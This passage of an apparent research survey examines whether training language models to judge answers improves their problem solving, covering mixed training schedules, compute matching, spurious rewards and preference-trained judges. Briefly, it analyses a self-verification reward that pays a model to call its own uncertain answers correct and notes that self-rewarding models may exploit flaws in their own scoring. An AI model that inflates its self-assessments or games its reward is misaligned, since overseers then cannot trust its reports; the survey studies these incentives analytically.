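A moderate amount of judge training looks better than none, and replacing all the solving with judging looks worse. The evidence for exactly 20% judging is weak, because its lead over 50% shrinks to about half a point without LiveCodeBench, and the researchers chose the best proportion using the same benchmarks on which they reported its results.

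Mixed training also helped with logic puzzles, although both versions of the model had trained only on programming. Qwen3-4B averaged 46.7% on four sets of reasoning questions before training, 48.8% after generation training and 52.8% after mixed training. The mixed version was ahead on all four sets. Duo and colleagues similarly found that judging practice in mathematics helped on tasks outside mathematics. For someone training a general-purpose model, improvement on other subjects may matter more than another point or two on the training subject.

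### Putting the answer and the verdict in one output

Judging can greatly increase the compute needed for training. If a model writes k answers to each of N problems and judges every answer m times, it produces N·k·(1 + m) outputs instead of N·k. With 128 problems, eight answers each and eight judgments per answer, that is 9,216 outputs instead of 1,024. Chen and colleagues avoid most of this extra computation by judging only 128 of the 1,024 answers.

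Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, avoid it by having the model write its reasoning, its answer and a verdict on that answer in a single output. The reward depends on both the answer and the verdict:

| | Model calls its answer correct | Model calls its answer incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 0.25 |

These rewards encourage the model to judge its own answers leniently. If an answer has probability p of being correct, calling it correct earns p on average, and calling it incorrect earns 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p). The first is larger whenever p is above one third, so a model that is only 40% sure of its answer does best to call it correct. The rewards don't encourage the model to write bad answers on purpose, though. A deliberately wrong answer labelled incorrect earns 0.25, and an answer with any chance of being correct can earn more than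 that on average.

Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics. They report better solving and better judging than existing methods, in 51% to 71% of the training time. But they also periodically replaced the reference copy in the drift penalty with the current model, which lets training move the model further and could improve solving without any judging. The result is therefore better evidence that combined training can save time than that training on judging improves solving.

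### Where mixing did worse

The clearest failure is Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 37.2% when trained on both solving and judging and 38.9% when trained on solving alone. Almost all of the loss comes from two small competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025, where the mixed version scored 6.1 and 8.3 points lower. On the two largest benchmarks, MATH500 and OlympiadBench, it scored more than 2.5 points higher. The average gives every benchmark equal weight, so a few competition problems are enough to turn a gain into a loss.

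Chen and colleagues argue that when a single step trains both tasks, solving dominates and judging has little influence. They criticize several earlier methods on these grounds, including the joint objective in *From Solving to Verifying* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Their argument would fit the result for their 3-billion-parameter model, which had the same average score whether it was trained on both tasks or on solving alone. It doesn't explain why the larger model got worse, and it fits poorly with Duo and colleagues' view that the two tasks disrupt each other.

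The proportion of judging doesn't settle the matter either. Half of the outputs in Singh and colleagues' training were judgments, and their model improved on every benchmark. The studies differ in many other ways, including the models, the rewards and the source of the candidate answers, so they don't show which schedule is best. Alternating did best in the only comparison of all three schedules, but that comparison covers one family of small models and one subject.

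### Equal steps and equal computation

Combined training can look better simply because it uses more computation. All of these studies hold something equal, but not always the same thing.

Duo and colleagues match the number of updates, but the two training methods aren't close to equal in the number of outputs they require. With 256 inputs per step and eight outputs for each, both models sampled at least 512,000 outputs during training. The combined version also needed the 1.8 million answers that supplied its candidates, three and a half times as many outputs as the training itself. The developer generates those answers only once, while the shorter answers save computation every time someone uses the model.

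Chen and colleagues also match the number of updates, but their judging steps sample twice as many outputs as their solving steps, so judging first takes about 40% more outputs than solving alone. Alternating uses less computation because the judging phases reuse answers from the preceding solving phase. They acknowledge that adding judging still requires extra computation.

The second-order rollout study instead uses the same training problems for both methods. A problem with both right and wrong answers can supply two candidates for judging. With five critiques of each candidate in addition to the five original answers, that problem would produce 15 outputs instead of five. The study says its method trades computation for performance and learns more slowly than generation training. It is therefore unclear whether generation training with two or three times as many samples would have closed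 the gap of 2 to 3 points.

Only the two programming studies used close to equal computation for both versions. Singh and colleagues gave both versions eight outputs per problem and the same number of steps. Training the baseline for longer with fewer outputs per problem didn't help it. Ruan and colleagues gave both versions the same number of tasks and eight outputs per task. Their combined version needed extra programs to judge, but only for a fifth of the problems.

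Equal numbers of outputs don't guarantee equal computation, because outputs differ in length. A judge also has to process the programs it assesses, and a pairwise judge has to process two at a time. Ruan and colleagues' combined model wrote longer reasoning than the generation-trained one, so part of its higher accuracy may come from using more computation at test time. Duo and colleagues' combined model was more accurate than its baseline despite writing much shorter mathematics answers, so longer outputs can't explain every gain.

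### Single runs and weak baselines

Two training runs with identical settings can finish with different scores, which matters when the differences being compared are only 1 or 2 points. These studies report one score per setting, with no measure of how much it would vary between runs. Agreement across models partly makes up for this. With each study's preferred schedule, combined training has a higher average score than generation training alone for all 12 models. If each comparison were a coin flip, that would happen about once in 4,000 tries.

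That calculation is too generous, because the researchers could choose which schedule to prefer after seeing the results. Across all three schedules and three model sizes in Chen and colleagues' results, combined training beat training on solving alone in six of nine comparisons, tied in one and did worse in two. The five gains in the second-order rollout study are more convincing, since they all come from the same method and are nearly the same size.

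The other concern is that generation training may not have worked properly in the baselines. It apparently didn't for Chen and colleagues, at least on MATH500. Duo and colleagues' baseline gained only 2.1 points in mathematics and got worse elsewhere, although their model was already strong and had little room to improve. Ruan and colleagues' baselines gained 0.9 and 1.8 points. Better generation training alone might have matched any of the results from combined training.

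Training made the models' answers longer in Singh and colleagues' experiments, and the baseline, the generation-trained model, hit the length limit especially often. The researchers let unfinished answers continue for another 2,000 tokens, and if the model was still reasoning, they added an instruction to give its answer. This is fairer than counting every unfinished answer as wrong, but a program written after reasoning is cut short is probably worse than one the model reaches by itself. Some of the gain on CodeContests may therefore reflect the length limit's effect on the baseline rather than better programming.

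The strongest baseline is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the second-order rollout study, where generation training raised its MATH500 score from 48.2% to 72.3%. Mixing in judging still added 2.2 points to the average. A poor baseline is unlikely to explain this gain, but computation was less equal in this study than in any of the others. Singh and colleagues matched computation best, but their baseline had a length problem. Ruan and colleagues' study has a reasonably sound baseline and reasonably well-matched computation, and its gains of 1.5 and 1.7 points are among the smallest.

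## Why might learning to judge change how a model generates?

Judge-only training never rewards a model for solving a problem, yet it sometimes makes the model better at solving problems. There are at least five possible reasons. The model may be practising solving while it judges, or learning to notice its own mistakes. It may pick up a different way of writing, or benefit from reinforcement learning in ways that have little to do with judging. In combined training, it may also learn more from the same problems. Several of these reasons could apply at once, and they may differ between models.

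### Hidden practice at solving

Duo and colleagues show the judge a question and a proposed answer and ask it to "analyze concisely" whether the answer is correct. Suppose the question is how many positive divisors 60 has, and the proposed answer is 10. A judge might write:

> 60 is 2² × 3 × 5. A divisor can contain zero, one or two 2s, zero or one 3, and zero or one 5, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possibilities. The proposed answer is 10, so it is incorrect. Verdict: 0.

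The first two sentences are a complete solution. Because the verdict is right, the update makes the whole text more probable, including the solution.

A judge that always solves the problem itself and compares answers gets a weaker form of generation training. Suppose the correct answer is 12. If the proposed answer is also 12, the judge accepts it only when its own solution gives 12, so eight judgments earn the same rewards as eight solutions would. If the proposed answer is 10, the judge correctly rejects it whether its own solution gives 12 or 11, and loses the reward only when it also gets 10. In a balanced batch, about half of the candidates are wrong, so the incentive to solve correctly is weak in about half of the judgments.

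If judge-only training helped only through hidden practice, it should have roughly the same effects as generation training, but smaller. The results of *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* fit this well, since judge-only training produced between a quarter and a little under half of the gain from generation training. Duo and colleagues' results fit less well, because judge-only training improved performance in subjects outside mathematics, while generation training lowered it in most of them. The *VeriThinker* result is even harder to explain this way, because accuracy rose slightly even though the fixed verdict sentences left no room for a solution.

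Judges also don't always solve the problem themselves. *S2J* (2025) addresses judges that fail to use their own problem-solving ability. It tells the judge to solve the problem before judging and adds a separate reward for a correct solution, so the total reward is R_solve + R_judge. This makes solving an explicit part of training rather than a side effect of judging, but the method is meant to improve judging.

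Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the idea in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, though with supervised learning. They had each model critique its own answers to mathematics problems and kept only the critiques that agreed with the reference answers. They trained one copy of each model on these critiques and another on the same number of the model's own correct solutions. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

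| Model | Before training | Trained on own solutions | Trained on own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 47.2% | 46.1% | 47.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.8% |

Training on critiques improved all four models more than training on solutions did, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. This suggests that critiques do more than supply solutions. But the critiques of wrong answers included correct solutions to problems that the model had just got wrong, while many of the plain solutions may have been to problems it found easy. Critiques of wrong answers also produced most of the improvement. A thousand of them, with no critiques of right answers, raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 58.5% to 60.8%. A fairer control would use only solutions to problems that the model sometimes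 gets wrong.

A better test would vary how much solving the judge has to do, for example by showing one judge only the final answers and another the full working. If learning to judge helps mainly by giving the model practice at solving, the first judge should improve more at solving. If it helps mainly by teaching the model to spot errors, the second should improve more.

### Noticing mistakes while reasoning

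A model that has learned to find errors in finished answers may also find them in its own unfinished reasoning. It would then recover from more of its mistakes, even if it made as many as before.

Chen and colleagues tested this by planting mistakes in partial solutions. They collected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reasoning on 1,545 problems from several benchmarks and had GPT-4.1 rewrite it into partial solutions of different lengths, with errors inserted. The tested model received the problem and a flawed partial solution, and had to continue to a final answer. In the example about 60, the partial solution might claim that a divisor must contain at least one 2, which leaves only eight possibilities. A model that continues from this claim answers 8, but it can still reach 12 if it notices the error.

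The judge-trained model reached the right answer considerably more often than the untrained model or the generation-trained one. The generation-trained model did only marginally better than the untrained one. This is the most direct evidence for any of the five explanations, and unlike Chen and colleagues' main results, this comparison includes the untrained model.

But the test counts only the final answer, so a model could also succeed by ignoring the flawed beginning and starting again. No matching test used correct beginnings, so the result doesn't show whether the judge-trained model is better at recovering from errors or just better at finishing solutions. The planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Judge training teaches a model to look for errors in text it is given, and a beginning rewritten by GPT-4.1 closely resembles the candidate answers it learned to judge.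 The model may be less likely to catch mistakes in its own reasoning, since those are mistakes it tends to make.

Better recovery also doesn't seem to have helped much in ordinary problem solving. In the best available comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score was about the same after judge-only training. Perhaps the model rarely makes the kind of mistake it has learned to catch.

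Wang and colleagues measured correction separately from solving. They had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B review and revise another model's answers to the 30 problems on AIME 2024. The other model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, had solved seven. Before critique training, the reviewer fixed one wrong answer and made two right ones wrong. After training, it fixed four and made one wrong, for a total of ten correct answers. But the same trained model solves about 60% of these problems when it starts from scratch. Seeing a flawed answer apparently misled it even after it had practised criticising such answers.

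They also report that the share of words such as "wait" that appeared in correct answers rose from 38% to 43%, which they take as a sign of more effective reflection. But this share rises whenever more answers are correct, even if the reflection doesn't help.

Practice at correcting mistakes can improve a model's first attempts. This happened with the generator in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, even though only its final revised answer counted toward the reward. But the generator was rewarded for correct solutions, so its improvement doesn't show that practice at giving verdicts has the same effect.

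Chen and colleagues' test lacks a simple control in which each model continues from both a correct and a flawed version of the same beginning. Success should rise on both versions if judge training helps through hidden practice, but mainly on the flawed one if it helps through better error detection. Suppose success rose from 40% to 55% on flawed beginnings and from 80% to 83% on correct ones. Then 12 of the 15 points gained on flawed beginnings would be specific to errors. The test should also include the model's own mistakes.

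### A different style of writing

Duo and colleagues suggest that judge training changes how a model expresses its reasoning, and that this change leads to shorter, more direct solutions after later generation training. They expect the model to reject bad approaches before writing them out. They support this with two measurements.

The first measurement uses *perplexity*, which shows how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens, it is

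PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to token t. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, and if every token had a probability of one third, it would be 3. Duo and colleagues sampled ten outputs at each training step and measured their perplexity under the original model. It stayed nearly flat during generation training and rose noticeably during judge training.

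This shows that the judge-trained model writes text the original model would have been less likely to write, but not that its reasoning is better, since terser sentences, an unusual layout or plain mistakes would also raise perplexity. Duo and colleagues don't specify whether the sampled outputs were judgments or solutions. If they were judgments, the change may be weak evidence of how the model writes when it solves a problem.

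For the other measurement, they counted 14 words that often mark a change of direction, including "but", "however", "actually" and "wait", in 1,000 outputs per step. Both the number of these words and their frequency fell substantially. The drop in frequency matters more, because shorter answers contain fewer of every word. However, they made these counts during the generation training that followed the judging stage, and they give no counts for a model that had only generation training, so it's unclear whether judge training caused the decline.

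A drop in these words also doesn't necessarily mean that the model prunes better internally. A model can abandon an approach without writing "but", and it can use "while" or "still" for other reasons. It might also write fewer of these words because it has stopped exploring alternatives that it should have explored. To show pruning, researchers would need to find that the model starts fewer dead ends on equally difficult problems, or find signs inside the model that it considered and rejected an approach it never wrote down.

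Answer lengths give little support to the idea that judge-only training prunes the search. After this training, answers were 6% to 10% longer on four of the five mathematics benchmarks. On the fifth, HMMT, they were 28% shorter, and accuracy rose more than on the other four. Answers to science questions became about a third shorter, and answers to general-knowledge questions about half as long. The model may just have become used to brevity, because it is told to give a concise analysis when judging but to think step by step when solving.

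If the improvement comes from style, a model should gain just as much from copying the style without judging anything. Researchers could test this by rewriting the original model's solutions in the judge-trained model's style, leaving the mathematics unchanged, and training a fresh copy of the original model on the rewritten solutions.

### Effects of reinforcement learning in general

Some models get much better at mathematics even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B to solve problems. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training.

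| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding answers at random produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones. However, random rewards mostly did not help Llama and OLMo models.

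The explanation seems to be partly what the model could already do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its reasoning as Python code, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. All the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more. Prompts that encouraged code also raised accuracy. So a change in style can greatly improve a model's scores without teaching it any mathematics.

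In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to the rule that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit of 108%, so only the lower limit of 72% constrains it. A token with a probability of 2% can reach both limits, 1.6% and 2.4%. Random rewards therefore tend to favour what the model was already likely to write.

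Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to benchmark problems that Qwen models had seen before. This fits Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. The rewards that didn't use correct answers changed scores there by −0.4 to 4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that the limiting rule makes outputs more predictable, but that this alone doesn't improve accuracy.

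Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. They trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development. A version from late in its main training phase gained 79.5 points on average when correct answers were rewarded and only 4.3 points with random rewards. A slightly later version, which had begun training on more specialised data, gained 26.8 points with random rewards, but its results varied widely. Four of its eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. Some other versions got worse on average.

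The model family therefore doesn't reliably predict whether random rewards will help, and the prompt also matters. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. They report the same contrast in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

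This makes it harder to attribute the gains from judge-only training to learning to judge. If a model can get better at arithmetic by responding to nonsense under a mathematical instruction, it could presumably also do so by responding to a real problem with a proposed answer attached. Many of the judge-only results also come from Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B improved even when wrong answers earned the reward, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not. Duo and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues trained models from the same family as Qwen3-8B.

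The best evidence against a purely general effect comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It gained 5.1 points on average from judge-only training in the second-order rollout experiments, but Shao and colleagues could not improve it with random rewards. The comparison is indirect because the training settings differed.

A control with random labels would test this properly. Before training, a coin flip would label each candidate correct or incorrect, and all eight judgments of that candidate would be scored against that label. Every readable verdict would have an even chance of earning the reward, whether or not it was right. The judge would still read the same problems, write the same kind of analysis and learn to give its verdict in the required form. If the model still improved at solving problems, that gain could not come from learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

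None of the four reinforcement learning experiments on judge-only training included this control. The version of *Spurious Rewards* published in 2026 recommends such baselines, and Gupta and Joshi recommend testing them on more than one model family and on benchmarks newer than the models. One run per model would not be enough, because Mao and colleagues' runs varied so much.

### More training from the same problems

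In combined training, judging may help because it gives the model more to learn from. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight answers are all correct or all wrong, and it learns nothing from them. If it judges a candidate answer to the same problem correctly only 70% of the time, its eight verdicts are all correct or all wrong in about 6% of groups. Judging can therefore keep a problem useful for training after the model has nearly learned to solve it.

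The second-order rollout paper describes the extra judging data as something of a "free lunch" because it needs no new problems. But the method filters out problems whose answers are all correct or all wrong, so the extra training uses only problems the generator could already learn from.

This explanation can't account for a gain from judge-only training, which includes no generation training for judging to supplement. If it were correct, the advantage of combined training should also disappear when the comparison model gets an equal number of useful outputs. Singh and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues roughly matched the number of outputs, and their combined versions still did better. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, though the outputs may not have been equally informative.

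Wang and colleagues' supervised experiments are another small piece of evidence. When they increased the training data for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 1,000 to 6,000 examples, training on critiques helped more than training on solutions, and the gains from both levelled off. If critiques were useful only as extra data, more solutions should have closed the gap. But the differences for this model were less than a point, and it could already write the solutions it was learning to imitate.

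A direct test would add the same amount of data to ordinary generation training in each of three runs: judgments in one, more solutions to the same problems in another, and solutions to new problems in the third. If solutions to new problems helped as much as judgments, the benefit would probably come from the extra training data. If judgments helped more, learning to judge would have to provide some benefit beyond that of extra data.

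### Looking inside the model

All five explanations would be easier to assess if researchers knew how much a model's solving and judging rely on the same internal computations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" on all 1,200 trials of a test in which half of the proposed answers were wrong. Yet a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, distinguished valid answers from invalid ones with 89.8% accuracy. The model already had much of the information it needed but did not use it in its verdict, so judge training could in principle improve verdicts while changing very little else.

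*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) found, in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, that a model's judgment can remain readable inside it even when its stated verdict changes. The disruption happens late in the network, after the judgment has formed. If judge training mainly repairs this late stage, there is little reason to expect it to make the model better at solving problems. That might be why judging often improves much more than solving.

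*Represented but misread* (2026) separates what a model represents from how the model turns that into an answer, and tests whether a probe trained on one version of a model still works on another. Using the same method to compare a model before and after judge training could show whether the training changes how the model represents problems or only improves how it reports its judgments.

There is also some evidence that judging and generating use some of the same components inside a model. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identified components that three judging tasks share. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B both used many of these components to answer questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning. Gemma used them far more than Qwen did when checking factual claims, so the overlap depends on the model. However, the reasoning questions had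 yes-or-no answers, so answering them is more like judging than writing a solution is.

A more direct measure would compare the updates themselves. Let g_solve be the direction in which a small change to the parameters most improves solving, and g_judge the same for judging. A small judging update of size η changes solving performance by about

η × (g_solve · g_judge)

so solving improves when the two directions have a positive cosine, meaning that they point partly the same way. Nobody seems to have published this measurement for solving and judging. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) tries to prevent interference by applying the answer reward only to answer tokens and the judging reward only to the self-assessment. But both rewards still update the same parameters, so the two kinds of training can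 still help or hurt each other.

The measurement would also have to hold for new problems. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) proves a bound that can be used here. Let F be the cosine between the judging and solving updates on the training problems, and T the cosine between the solving updates on the training problems and on new ones. The cosine between judging on the training problems and solving new ones is then at least

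F·T − √(1 − F²) × √(1 − T²)

If F and T are both 0.8, this is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so a small judging update is certain to help. If both are 0.7, it is slightly below zero, so the update is not guaranteed to help.

Measured cosines can be far smaller. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) measured the alignment between generation training on one set of problems and on competition problems. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the cosine was only 0.026, with an error of 0.021. With T that small, the bound guarantees a benefit only if F is almost exactly 1. Since even training on two sets of problems to solve shows so little alignment by this measure, detecting an overlap between solving and judging would take a very large number of samples.

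## How does training on preference labels compare?

Outcome labels require a checker, and most chatbot requests don't have one. No program can decide which of two apology letters is better, but a person or a strong language model can read both and pick one. Preference labels like these cover far more tasks than outcome labels do, but they don't record what made the chosen answer better.

Outcome labels treat the earlier programs A and D as equal because both pass every test. An annotator might prefer A because it is easier to read, which is useful information that a test suite can't supply. But the annotator might also mistakenly prefer B to A, because B is shorter and its bug shows up only when the largest number repeats. Both preferences produce the same kind of label, so the label alone doesn't show whether it reflects correctness, taste or error.

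### Scores that predict preferences

The classical method trains a *reward model*, which reads a request and an answer and outputs a single number. Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If answers a and b have scores r_a and r_b, the probability that an annotator prefers a is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers a is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Training minimises −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose a, the loss is 0.31 and the scores move a little further apart. If the annotator chose b, the loss is 1.31 and a larger update raises b's score relative to a's.

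The scores can also reflect disagreement among annotators. If 73% of them choose answer a, the best fit puts its score about 1 above the other answer's, and a more even split gives a smaller difference. Only the difference affects the fit, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. No particular score therefore means "correct", and one of two wrong programs can still score far higher than the other.

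### Judges that reason before they choose

In the newer method, the judge reads both answers, writes out its reasoning and names the better one. It gets a reward of 1 if its choice matches the preference label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO uses these rewards to update the judge. The same algorithm can also train a judge on verifiable labels. Bai and colleagues trained their judge of database queries this way, but got their labels by running the queries.

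This reward discards the strength of a preference. If 73% of annotators choose answer *a*, a judge that always picks *a* earns 0.73 on average, while one that picks *a* 73% of the time earns only about 0.61. Training therefore favours always picking the majority's choice, however narrow the majority.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained Llama judges this way on 22,000 pairs, none of which came from human annotators. In 5,000 pairs, the worse answer is a solution to a mathematics problem that doesn't reach the known result, so these are outcome labels. For the other 17,000, a model alters a real request to a chatbot and answers the altered version, and that answer counts as the worse one. If the user asked for a vegetarian menu for six, the worse answer might be a menu for two with fish. Such a label mostly reflects whether an answer fits the request, rather than taste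 or strict correctness.

PPE, a large test of judges, measures how well this training generalizes. One part contains pairs of answers to checkable questions, and the other contains choices people made between chatbot answers. Random guessing scores 50% on both.

| Judge | Checkable questions | Human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| The same model after J1 training | 59.2% | 60.3% |
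| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, untrained | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| The same model after J1 training | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a conventional reward model | 66.7% | 68.3% |

The larger judge gained 7.2 points on checkable questions and only 0.4 on human choices, although more than three quarters of its training pairs came from chats. This may be partly because people disagree, which limits how well any judge can match their choices. Even DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, matched only 68.0% of them. The constructed labels also leave out most of what people disagree about. The conventional reward model, trained on 237,000 pairs, did better on human choices and worse on checkable questions. However, it differs from the Llama judges in size and origin as well as labels.

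The 2025 version of *J1* doesn't include a judge trained on only one of the two kinds of pair, so the mathematics pairs may account for most of the gain on checkable questions. In a later poster, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain on the same questions, from 66.5% to 76.8%, for a Qwen3-32B judge trained on both pairwise and pointwise judging.

Preference pairs can also train a pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately. Both scores earn a reward if the better answer scores higher. Scoring answers separately avoids a serious weakness of pairwise judges, whose verdicts can depend on which answer comes first. The pairwise 8-billion-parameter judge was right about 59% of the time in one order and 58% in the other, but it was right in both orders for only 39.1% of pairs. Rewarding it only when it got both orders right raised this to 43.9%. The pointwise judge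 scored the better answer higher in 53.8% of pairs. However, its scores only rank answers, because nothing in its training ties any score to correctness.

Huang, He and Zhou (2026) also found, in *Think-J*, that a judge trained with reinforcement learning to think before giving its verdict beat judges that classify answers directly.

### Human preferences and checked answers together

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined the two sources of labels more openly. The researchers trained their judge, TIR-Judge, on about 26,000 pairs. Some came from collections of human preferences about helpfulness, safety and other qualities. For the rest, they sampled answers to mathematics, general reasoning and instruction-following problems and used reference solutions or programs to determine which answers were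 right.

TIR-Judge can also write and run Python code before it decides. In one test, a user asked for a letter written all in capitals that used the letter O at least 40 times. The trained judge's code counted 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second, and found that the second wasn't all in capitals, so the judge chose the first. Untrained Qwen3-8B tried to count by reading, got 23 and 20, and chose the second. A judge that can run code can write its own partial checker for requests that don't come with one.

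On the checkable part of PPE, Qwen3-8B picked the better answer in 65.5% of pairs before training and 75.7% after it. Adding code execution without training raised accuracy only to 65.7%, so the model had to learn to use the tool. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 improved more, from 60.4% to 76.3%. Both judges alternated between reinforcement learning and supervised training on their own successful attempts, without imitating a stronger model's judgments.

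Xu and colleagues also varied the training data. Judges trained only on chat or only on reasoning transferred poorly to other kinds of task, and the full mixture generalised better. The tasks changed along with the labels, and some of the reasoning pairs also came from preference collections, so these results don't isolate the effect of using preference labels rather than outcome labels. Xu and colleagues mainly blame the poor transfer on a shortage of training prompts that call for code. When they kept the data the same and turned code execution off, the judge got worse at reasoning and instruction following but slightly better at chat and safety.

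### Can judging preferences improve generation?

The studies so far measured only judging. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, also tested whether preference training improves a model's own answers. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, and 40,000 pairs of responses to questions about images. People or GPT models had labelled the better response in each pair, or called a tie. The reward was

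r = 0.9 × r_pref + 0.1 × r_format

where r_pref is 1 if the verdict matches the label and r_format is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and answer in the required form. The model earned nothing for answering the image questions itself, so this is judge-only training on preference labels.

Wang and colleagues report a relative gain of 5.7% in the average score, which rose 3.1 points, from 54.3 to 57.4. That average includes two benchmarks that test judging and leaves out two that test computer use. The next table separates judging from everything else. Some of its averages are calculated from the published scores.

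| Version of the model | 22 benchmarks of answering | 2 benchmarks of judging |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.4 | 61.3 |
| Untrained, told to reason first | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| Trained on the judging task, rewarded for format only | 54.0 | 62.6 |
| Trained on preference labels | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Trained to solve problems | 56.7 | 57.2 |

Excluding the judging benchmarks, answering still improved by 3.0 points, so this gain doesn't come from counting better judging as better generation. The gain was largest on two video reasoning tests (6.9 points on average) and smallest on charts (1.2 points). The 3.0-point gain nearly matched the 3.3 points from generation training on 70,000 problems.

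The format-only version is a control that the reinforcement learning experiments on outcome labels lacked. It was trained on the same pairs and task, but its reward didn't depend on the labels. It gained only 0.6 points over the untrained model, so about 2.4 of the 3.0 points seem to depend on the preference labels. This control is less strict than random labels, though, because the updates stop once the model reliably uses the right format, whereas random labels would keep changing the model throughout training. Since random rewards can improve some Qwen models, part of the 2.4 points could still come from something other than the labels. Wang and colleagues also report gains for Llama-3.2-Vision, which makes an effect specific to Qwen less likely.

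Transfer therefore doesn't seem to require outcome labels, but many of these preference labels probably carry information about correctness. If one response describes a red car and the image shows a blue one, an annotator will usually choose the other response. Wang and colleagues think the training helps partly because the model learns to spot details that don't match the image. The result therefore isn't evidence that learning people's taste improves a model's problem solving. Training on preferences between equally accurate poems, for example, might not improve it at all.

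They also tested ways to combine judging with generation training. Mixing the two kinds of data gave an average of 55.5 on the 22 answering benchmarks, worse than either kind alone. Training on judging first and then solving gave 56.5, while solving first and then judging gave 57.5. Putting solving first reverses the order Duo and colleagues used with outcome labels, though it resembles LongCat's. The solving-first model beat generation training alone by only 0.8 points, and it had an extra 40,000 training examples. They did not test using the extra training for more problems to solve.

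Imitation didn't work in place of reinforcement learning. Training the model to reproduce GPT's written explanations for the same number of pairs barely improved its judging and slightly lowered its average on the answering benchmarks, to 52.8. By contrast, *Critique Fine-Tuning* reported large gains, perhaps because a critique of a mathematics answer reveals more of the solution than an explanation of why one image description is better than another does.

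Wang and colleagues also tracked judging and answering during training. Both improved for about 200 steps. Judging then fluctuated, while answering peaked around step 350 and declined. The early rise is weak evidence that better judging caused better answering, because any two skills that improve with training will rise together. The later decline suggests that the benefit depends on stopping training early enough.

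### Preference labels for judging, outcome labels for solving

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, trained one model on both kinds of label, each for a different role. On mathematics and code problems, a checker rewards correct answers. On preference data, the model scores several responses, and the reward measures how well its ranking matches the labelled one:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

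Three responses form three pairs, so a ranking with one pair in the wrong order receives (2 − 1)/3, or one third. On open-ended requests, the model writes eight responses and its own scores serve as the rewards.

The last part builds on *self-rewarding language models*, a 2024 approach in which a model writes several responses to each request, labels the ones it scores higher as preferred, trains on those labels, and repeats the process. A later extension, meta-rewarding, has the model also evaluate its own judgments, because judging tends to fall behind as generation improves. Lu and colleagues argue that a model needs outside preference data to learn to judge, since otherwise it may learn to exploit flaws in its own scoring.

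Their comparison model trained on the same checkable problems and open-ended requests, but a separate reward model scored the open-ended responses. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Separate reward model | URPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 32.7% | 35.7% |
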